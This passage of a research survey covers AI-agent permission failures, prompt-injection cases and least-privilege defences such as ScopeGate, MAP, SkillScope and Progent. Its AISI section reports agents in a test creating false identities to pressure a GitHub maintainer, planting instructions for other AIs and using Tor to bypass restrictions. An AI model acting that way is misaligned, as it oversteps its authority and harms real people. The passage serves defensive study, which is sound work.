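An agent can also disclose private data when nobody is trying to deceive it. Okta, which sells identity and authorization software, recounts a scenario from an OpenID Foundation whitepaper. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a shared Slack channel and connects it with their own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves files that the officer is allowed to read, including executives' salaries, and posts its answer where everyone in the channel can see it. The permission check at retrieval was correct for the officer, but nothing checked whether the other people in the channel were allowed to see the data.

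Okta's remedy is to use only information that every recipient may see. If P(x) is the set of documents that person x may read, and the channel's members are x₁ to xₙ, the agent may retrieve only documents in

P(x₁) ∩ P(x₂) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ).

Suppose the officer may read the budget, the pay plan and the salary list, a finance manager may read the budget and the pay plan, and the analyst may read only the budget. The budget is the only document all three may read, so the agent answers from that. Okta recommends computing this intersection before retrieval and giving the agent a credential limited to the result. The model then never receives the salaries, so it cannot reveal them in a paraphrase that a filter on the finished answer might miss.

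The rule can be restrictive in a large channel. If a contractor with no access to finance documents joins, the members no longer all have access to any of those documents, so the agent can't answer the question in the channel. It could reply to the officer privately instead. Someone who joins next week may also be able to read today's answer, so checking the current members' access does not cover every future reader.

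Checking recipients would also have exposed the problem in several attacks. Invariant Labs' agent put private data in a public pull request, the Supabase agent put it in a customer's ticket, and the ServiceNow agent put it in a ticket that a low-privileged user could read. In each case, some people who could read the destination lacked permission to see the data.

But computing the intersection before retrieval would not always have been enough. When the GitHub agent opened the private repositories, the only person reading its conversation was the repositories' owner. The audience changed when the agent wrote to a public page. At that point, the system would have had to check permissions again and know which private data the agent had already read.

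Okta presents EchoLeak and BodySnatcher as examples of the same gap, but its remedy of intersecting the readers' permissions fits them less well. In EchoLeak, the recipient was the attacker's server, which was not on any membership list. To count it as a reader, the system would have had to recognise that loading an image discloses information to whoever runs the server at that address. In BodySnatcher, the system misidentified the requester, and intersecting the readers' permissions would not have corrected that error.

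### Unsanctioned actions without an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of failure in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

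In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent files to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

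The agents were pursuing the task AISI had set, not instructions injected by an outsider. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe that they could not solve the task within the intended limits. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what they did. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or actions on the open internet because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

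The agents did not break out of their test environment, either. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access to download tools, and had turned off the model providers' misuse filters. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The incident had the same precondition as a confused deputy attack, because the agents could do much more than their task required. Strictly, it was not such an attack, since the agents were not serving anyone who lacked authority.

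The agents had open internet access as well as credentials. That access lets an agent do most of what any member of the public can, including opening accounts, writing to strangers and proposing changes to public code. An audit of the agents' credentials would not have listed these abilities.

A narrower network permission could have allowed downloads from a few approved sites and blocked everything else, including Tor, the anonymity network an agent used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Approving whole sites might still have been too broad. If a tool came from GitHub, for example, the rule would have to allow the download but block new accounts, messages and pull requests.

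AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these. It also plans to introduce monitoring that can block actions as they happen. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, although some had limited effects and its staff worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

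### What incident reports can and cannot establish

Each of the five demonstrated attacks proves that an attacker could use their input to reach protected data or powers in a particular product and configuration. This refutes any claim that the configuration was safe, but it doesn't show how many organisations used that configuration or how many attackers tried to exploit it.

The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there were none, especially when an attack leaves little trace. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded EchoLeak's exploitation status as "none" only three days after public disclosure. Reddy and Gujral note that an affected employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image, and that the attacker could keep Copilot from citing the email. Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected is stronger evidence than the absence of complaints, because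 Microsoft ran the service and could investigate better than its customers could.

Published cases are not a random sample, because researchers tend to study popular products and failed attacks rarely lead to a report. Aim Security, Invariant Labs and AppOmni all sold products meant to address the problems they described. Their demonstrations can still be sound, but their commercial interest is a reason for caution about claims of how severe or widespread a problem is.

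AISI's report is unusual in including the runs where nothing went wrong. Something went wrong in ten of 122 runs (about 8%), and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten, out of its 43 runs (about 21%). These percentages cannot serve as estimates for agents in ordinary use, because they come from one set of difficult tasks under deliberately permissive conditions. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left online, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

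Counts of attempted attacks don't show how many succeeded. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as much indirect prompt injection in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. Attackers may have become more active, or detection may have improved.

Incident reports are least informative about defences that worked. The published accounts of EchoLeak describe how one carefully written email got past Microsoft's classifier, but they don't give the number of cruder emails the classifier had stopped.

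## Measurements of permissions in agent frameworks, servers and skills

Researchers have inspected published software in bulk to learn how common excessive permissions are, which incident reports cannot show. They have read source code and setup instructions, run programs in isolation, and sent test requests to servers on the open internet.

### What agent frameworks check before running a tool

A framework is ready-made code for building the program around a model. If a framework runs whatever call the model writes, so does every product built on it, unless a developer adds a check. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of two frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for both capability gates, which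 limit the tools exposed to the model, and checks that authorize each call.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can see, but none checks argument values against a policy by default. LangChain looks up the tool's name, usually confirms that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. The check on form can reject a word where an amount belongs, but it accepts any correctly formatted account number, including an attacker's. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary "not found" result and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

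These findings concern defaults in particular versions. Developers who use LangChain can add a component that pauses for human approval, and Stripe's remote server, which the audit did not cover, may check more than the public toolkit does. The audit therefore shows that whoever builds the agent is responsible for these checks, but it does not show how many developers neglect them.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to an imitation merchant account and gave it a fixed tool call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. Mellafe Zuvic then put an enforcement point called ScopeGate in front of the tool, and ScopeGate refused the same call because the operator's policy listed only the merchant's own account. ScopeGate runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

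| Order | What must be true | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The policy lists the tool | A misspelled or newly discovered tool |
| 2. Authorization | Each restricted argument has a value on the operator's list | A payout to an unknown account |
| 3. Money ceiling | The amount is an ordinary number from zero to the limit | A refund above the limit |
| 4. Idempotency | The program has supplied an identifier for recognising repeats | A payment that a retry could duplicate |

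ScopeGate allows calls that pass all four checks and refuses all others, including any that cause an error during checking. No language model takes part in the decision. The lists must come from the operator, never from a model's output, which an injection could have altered.

ScopeGate refused all 48 bypass attempts in a fixed set, which included lookalike characters, wrong data types and strange amounts. An earlier version had failed one of them by accepting the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount, because the check "is NaN greater than the limit?" returns false. In a second test, an attacking model, GLM-5.2, received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test and all four in another.

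The tests are small, and one author ran them with imitation payments. The zeros are also not very surprising, because comparing a value with a short list gives the same answer every time. Tests like these mostly find programming errors, such as the one with NaN. It is less clear whether an operator can write a short enough list. A merchant may have a single payout account, but the online shop in the earlier example might owe a refund to any of its 10,000 customers. ScopeGate requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so the shop would have to narrow the list to one customer before the assistant reads the ticket.

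A missing check matters more if the model often attempts unauthorized calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the attack text presented the harmful action as a step in the user's own task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The test ran in a sandbox, with no real money or data at stake. Mellafe Zuvic argues that companies are likely to use cheap models for high-volume work such as support tickets, but infers this from prices, without data on which models companies use.

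### Database servers that request more than they use

The damage a bad call can do also depends on the credential the tool uses. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the credentials that MCP servers use for databases. From 10,862 records in two public collections, they found 272 repositories of servers that use SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and were able to download 254 of them. They compared the access that each server's setup instructions request with the operations in its code, sorting both into three classes: reading data, changing data, and administration, such as creating or deleting tables.

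In 207 of the 254 repositories (81.5%), the instructions call for a higher class of permissions than the code appears to use. Forty-seven call for unlimited access, for example through the database's "superuser" account, and in 31 of those the code only reads data and adds rows. The instructions for one server recommend a superuser account to read three tables that describe the database. Forty-six repositories have passwords or complete connection details written into their code.

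The 81.5% figure may overstate the excess. Some database servers offer a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, and Ma and colleagues left out queries built at runtime. Such a server can need privileges that its code never mentions. Ma and colleagues also give no error rate for their sorting. The 47 requests for unlimited access are firmer evidence because they depend only on the wording of the instructions, though a careful user can still ignore those instructions and supply an account with narrower privileges.

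A database often can't correct the problem by itself. If a reporting server and a maintenance server share one account, their queries arrive under the same identity and the same rules apply to both. MAP, the enforcement layer that gives the paper its name, separates them by process, which is the operating system's term for a running program. An administrator assigns each server process p a ceiling P(p) from the ordered classes

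READONLY < WRITE < ADMIN.

When the process tries to send a database message m, MAP reads the first SQL keyword to find the class C(m) that the message requires. It lets the message out only if C(m) ≤ P(p). The database then applies its own rules, so an operation must pass both checks. MAP runs in the operating system kernel, so a misdirected server cannot skip its check.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reporting server that held an administrator's credential. Hostile text led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted the command. With a READONLY ceiling, the reporting query still worked, but the deletion failed before it reached the database. On the 123 servers they could get working, normal operations continued and MAP blocked the above-ceiling operations they tried. MAP added an average of 28 microseconds to a query and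 reduced median throughput from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second.

The three classes are coarse, so a READONLY ceiling would still let an agent read private tables, as Supabase's read-only mode does. MAP also requires the server and the database to run on the same machine, which excludes most hosted databases. It classifies each message by its first keyword alone, but PostgreSQL, one of the two database systems tested, accepts several commands in one message. A message that begins with SELECT and then deletes a table would therefore count as a read. The reported tests varied spacing and capital letters but did not include this case. MAP also lets unfamiliar message formats through to the database, whereas ScopeGate refuses any tool it doesn't recognise.

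### Skills that go beyond the user's request

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs so an agent can do a particular kind of work. A skill called "deep-work", found in a public marketplace, records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer, network settings and command history, even though the user asked only for the chart.

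Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, measured how often skills behave this way. Their definition depends on the task. An action a is excessive for a request p if

¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p),

that is, if the request does not authorize the action or the agent can complete the task without it. Sending a report to Telegram is therefore fine when the user asks for that and excessive when the user wants only a local summary.

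They collected 110,046 skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. For each skill, their software maps the steps in the instructions and scripts, picks out suspect actions, and has GPT-5.1 write user requests that would lead to them. It runs each request twice in a sandbox, the second time with the suspect action removed. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.

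SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills (9.6%) and in 7,033 of 16,743 tasks (42%). The software wrote tasks only for paths that lead to a suspect action, so the 42% does not estimate how often ordinary requests trigger excessive actions. The 9.6% is closer to a measure of prevalence, although one bad task is enough to count a skill, and unused skills count as much as popular ones. In 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, so a review of the scripts alone would miss most of it.

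Because a language model made the final judgments, Wu and colleagues compared them with human ones. Two people independently labeled 200 skills, and a third reviewed the cases they couldn't agree on. Half of the skills contained excessive actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the 100 clean ones. For individual actions in particular tasks, 93.5% of its positive judgments were correct, and it found 93.1% of the true cases. Wu and colleagues later reviewed samples of the positive results from the large study and confirmed 94.2% of the skills and 93.5% of the task cases, after weighting.

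The two checks are hard to reconcile. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of the clean skills in the marketplaces, about 3,700 of the 6,590 skills it reported would be false alarms. The later review implies fewer than 400 false alarms. One possible reason is that the labeled skills were harder to judge, since Wu and colleagues chose them to cover sensitive operations such as network access and running commands. Another is that the later reviewers worked from evidence SkillScope had assembled, including its explanations for the skills, and may have been too ready to agree with it. They also checked only skills that SkillScope had flagged, so their review can't show how many excessive skills it missed.

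SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the request calls for it. On the labeled skills, this cut the number of excessive actions across all tasks from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. With the actions deleted outright, it could complete only 144. But many of the new restrictions are sentences in the skill's instructions, which the model may overlook, as Wu and colleagues found in some of the remaining cases.

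Agents also choose tools with more privileges than the task needs even when no skill tells them to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who gave 11 agents 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents picked the more privileged tool over 30% of the time.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

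An MCP server that holds a user's credential needs to check whether each call comes from that user's agent. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that do not. For example, a user authorizes a server to work with a Slack account, and the server stores the authorization. A different program then calls the server, which carries out the request with the user's access. Huang and colleagues call this "caller identity confusion". It makes the server a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, even though it involves no prompt injection, because the attacker calls the tool directly.

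They analysed 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their software followed the code from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. Where the code was unclear, the software called the tool to see whether the call succeeded. On a sample of 100 projects, the authorization analysis missed 8–10% of cases and gave false positives in 4–5%.

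Huang and colleagues report that 2,846 servers (46.4%) were insecure. Some made no check, while others checked once and reused the result, or checked inconsistently. The paper lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 without a stated result. Among the 5,400 with a result, 52.7% were insecure. Servers with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, did no better, and only about a third of them were secure.

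These figures don't measure how many servers a stranger could exploit. The attack requires a server that the attacker can reach and that a legitimate user has already authorized. Many MCP servers are local and take calls only from the program that started them, so a missing check may do no harm there. The test software treated local and network servers alike, and the headline figure combines them. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That share, about 9%, is a better guide to severe flaws in widely used software, though the sample is small.

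Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied servers that were already online. They contacted 28,715 candidates found through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, without authentication. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth.

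Each of the 119 OAuth servers tested in depth had at least one flaw. The table lists the six most relevant here.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets a new client register any reply address | 114 |
| Lets a client omit or weaken the one-time secret that makes a stolen code useless | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user which address will receive the code | 72 |
| Doesn't properly compare the reply address with the registered one | 28 |
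| Accepts a client identity that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues count 325 flaws in total, although their figures for the nine types they tested add up to 335.

Several of these flaws are most dangerous together. If a server lets an attacker register their own website as the reply address and its consent page hides that address, a victim who follows the attacker's link can approve access without seeing where the code will go. The attacker can then take over the account, much as in the proxy attack that MCP's security documents describe. Open registration is partly meant to allow unfamiliar addresses, so the 114 cases matter most where the consent page also hides the address. The researchers reported the problems to the vendors, and nine flaws received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

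The finding that every server had a flaw comes from a small and unusual sample. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with open registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. They also had to exclude 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may have been better protected. Such results are not limited to agents. An earlier study they cite, OAuch, found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one threat unaddressed. Weakening the one-time secret worked against 43% of the providers that supported the secret, compared with 68% of the 119 MCP servers.

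### Excess permission before agents

Other kinds of software had too much access before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis which found that identities in cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that, for example, build and test code) had more privileges than they needed.

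*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined did not declare their permissions. According to the study, a workflow that declares nothing receives a token with write access. Such a workflow may have more access than it needs, but not always, because a repository's settings can also restrict the token and some workflows need to write.

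These percentages can't show whether agents are worse, because they measure different things. Microsoft compared permissions held with permissions used, Ma and colleagues compared instructions with code, and the 71.2% figure counts cases where a file lacks a line. The habits behind them look similar, though. A broad credential works the first time, and narrowing it takes effort.

The same excess is riskier in an agent, because injected text can make the agent use permissions it would otherwise leave unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an assistant that must summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two tools that read from that repository. If the user connects it with an older type of access token that has the broad "repo" scope, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them on every repository the user can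 access.

Agents also increasingly use tools that act on the outside world. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or act. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Most of these do medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some carry out financial transactions. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so the trend may mostly reflect coding agents. Stein monitored public repositories, which exclude companies' private, internal tools.

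### From possible reach to actual attacks

Source code and configuration can show what an agent or a stranger could reach, but not whether anyone has tried. Even the possible damage is hard to judge without checking what each server gives access to, as Zhou and colleagues found when they examined a random sample of the servers that required no authentication.

Most of the servers were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold anything sensitive. One, which a company had meant to keep internal, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A count of servers without authentication treats this server the same as a harmless demonstration. To learn whether a stranger had taken the records, the company would have needed logs of who had called the server and what it had returned.

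## Experiments that restrict which tool calls an agent may make

To measure how much harm a restriction on tool calls prevents, researchers give an agent ordinary work, plant attacks in what it reads, and compare runs with and without the restriction. A survey of deployed software can count excessive permissions, but it can't measure how much harm removing them would prevent. Several of the main experiments use the same benchmark, AgentDojo.

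### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks use four simulated settings: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), a bank account, a travel booking service, and the team chat program Slack. The agent's tools read and change the simulation, so a transfer changes the account balance but moves no real money.

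Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to the team lead, while the attacker wants it to send calendar events to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear among ordinary content, in a place where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a fixed program checks whether the agent sent the email or transferred money, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Later versions of the test set have more than 900 pairs.

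The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task, measured both with and without an attack. Researchers have to report both scores for a defence, because an agent that refuses every call would stop all attacks but complete no tasks. Surapani and colleagues would also measure false refusals, delay, the burden on users, and compatibility with a company's identity systems and audit logs.

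A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent failed before it reached the attack. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) ran a few AgentDojo tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The model never reached the injected text in the refund task, and it never finished the user's work in a task about adjusting rent. Neither task provides much evidence about the restriction under test.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

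Restricting an agent's tool calls from outside would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful of several suitable tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using the 544 scenarios that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites. Each scenario offers three tools with lower privileges and three with higher privileges, any of which could complete the task. For a question about a meeting, for example, the agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open email and files.

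An agent's choice of tool is over-privileged if a sufficient tool with a lower privilege level exists that the agent has not yet ruled out. The scenarios also make lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and give the agent five turns. If the agent meets an error and switches to an administrator's tool while another low-privilege tool remains untried, that choice counts as over-privileged.

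Six of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool over a weaker one in more than 30% of scenarios. They included two small open models, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama 3.1 8B at 55.9%. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The overall rates therefore combine a preference for powerful tools with a tendency to switch to them when weaker ones fail, and they probably overstate the problem in systems whose tools usually work.

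Training models to refuse harmful requests did not teach them to avoid using more privilege than a task needed. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Instructions in the prompt also helped, but less once tools began to fail.

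Agents may also choose over-privileged tools because nobody tells them how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level and cost to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools until all the weaker ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

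None of these scenarios involved an attacker. An injected instruction could make the model even more likely to pick the powerful tool, so a component outside the model has to withhold it.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan's September 2026 study tested whether software could choose an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. The dataset, which Noyan had released with *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, contains 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 possible permissions it needs. A language model wrote the labels from the company's policy document, and an expert who labeled tasks independently agreed almost completely with the model's labels.

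The permissions fall into three risk tiers. Four high-risk permissions carry a weight of 3, eight medium-risk ones a weight of 2, and three low-risk ones a weight of 1. An agent with all of them has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

If w(G) is the total weight of the permissions G that a system grants for a task, the share of exposure it removes is (31 − w(G)) / 31.

Three layers determine which permissions an agent gets. The first is a role ceiling, a fixed set of permissions for each department. The second is a classifier that uses the task description to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. It requires more confidence for riskier permissions, with recommended thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from the riskiest permissions to the least risky. The third layer removes forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the ability to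 make web requests, unless it works for the data department, whose policy allows both.

The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100.

| Layers in use | Average weight removed, of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
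| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The baseline in this comparison is an agent that holds every permission in the company, which few careful organisations would allow. An agent limited to its department's role is a fairer baseline. The role leaves an average weight of 22.35, of which the classifier removes 17.5, or 78.3%.

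A larger problem is that the score also rises when a system removes permissions the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, but only because the ceiling removed needed permissions from two tasks, which made the system worse.

The classifier's other results suggest that most of what it removed was unnecessary. It left tasks with an average weight of 4.89, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary. But it also denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% with the role ceiling. Such a task fails or waits for someone to grant the missing permission.

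Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the system in a company. Precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions, and fewer than 10% of tasks could lose something they needed. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, with six worked examples in its prompt. None of the settings met both conditions.

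| Classifier and setting | Precision | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 0.915 | 21% |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 0.941 | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large, with a fixed list controlling external email | 0.940 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.895 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 0.697 | 10% |

The forbidden combinations had no effect because the classifier never granted a pair they ruled out. Noyan therefore tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. A check applied only when the agent tried to use the second permission would have allowed those 56, but Noyan has not tested one.

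Every task in the dataset is honest, so the 84.4% measures how much an attacker could reach, not how many attacks fail. The figure also assumes an honest task description. If an employee pastes in a customer's complaint that says resolving it requires reading the database and emailing an outside address, Noyan expects the classifier to grant both permissions. In the worst case it would grant everything, leaving only the role ceiling's 27.9% and whatever the forbidden combinations remove.

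### Matching scopes to a task or a plan

A company can also narrow permissions when it issues an access token. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the authorization server compare the meaning of the scopes an agent requests with its assigned task, then issue a token with only the scopes the task needs. If the online shop's assistant asked to read orders, issue refunds and export the customer list to settle a complaint about one parcel, the server should leave out the export.

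The service can then enforce the limit by checking an ordinary token. But the match depends on someone's description of the task, as Noyan's classifier does, and the token can be no more precise than the available scopes. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues aim for finer limits. A request to pay Bob $100 authorizes that transfer but gives the agent no general power to make transfers. Surapani and colleagues point out that extracting such limits from ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a broader request than the user intended.

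*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which permissions an agent needs from the tool calls it plans to make. It first groups a service's tools by the OAuth scopes that allow them, and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader and more sensitive. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then solves an optimization problem to find the least permissive set of scopes that covers every call, and asks the user to approve any scope they haven't already granted. It keeps the user's credentials itself and forwards a call only if a granted scope allows it.

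MiniScope chooses scopes with a conventional algorithm, so the result is always minimal according to the hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the minimum in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The test used synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. The algorithm also identified six real connectors that held more permissions than they needed.

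The evaluation covered minimal permissions, running time and user effort, but not attacks. Zhu and colleagues prove only that MiniScope blocks calls outside the granted scopes. If a task needs a scope for sending mail, an injected message can still make the agent send mail to an unintended recipient. The plan comes from a model that MiniScope treats as untrusted, so an agent that has already read hostile text could propose a plan with extra calls. The user would then have to notice that the permission request is wrong.

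A task may also have more than one least-privilege set of permissions. Suppose an agent could share a report either by reading the file and emailing it or by changing the file's sharing settings. The first plan needs permission to send mail, the second needs permission to change who can see files, and neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope settles such cases by assigning costs, without discussing whether the lowest-cost choice is unique. Somebody has to choose those costs, which makes them part of the policy.

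### Progent: rules that change as the agent works

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes rules about argument values, which scopes usually leave out, and revises those rules during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

At the start, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, P₁, that allows only a search for that email. A separate program checks each call the agent makes against the policy. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the program blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

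The task on the to-do list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Given this task, the policy model proposes P₂, which also lets the agent read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, "alice", the model proposes P₃, which allows messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule in the policy allows sending email, so the agent's call to forward the inbox fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

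Progent treats these changes differently depending on whether they add permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver (a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together) checks this for all possible arguments. P₃ passes, but P₂ needs approval because it would allow calls that P₁ did not. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same.

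With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that utility stayed about the same. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

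Shi and colleagues obtained these main results by automatically approving every expansion, which they describe as the worst case. Nothing then stops the policy from growing if hostile text misleads the model that writes it. The 1.0% therefore shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sound policies, but does not test the guarantee about shrinking permissions. When the first policy stayed fixed, the rate was 2.5%. Refusing all expansions while accepting reductions gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and a careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

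The AgentDojo figures also leave out two attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the listing could change the facts in it instead. That is a fair reason to exclude these attacks from a test of injected instructions, but rules about tool calls can't stop them, because booking a hotel is the task.

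### AgentCap: a new permission for each call

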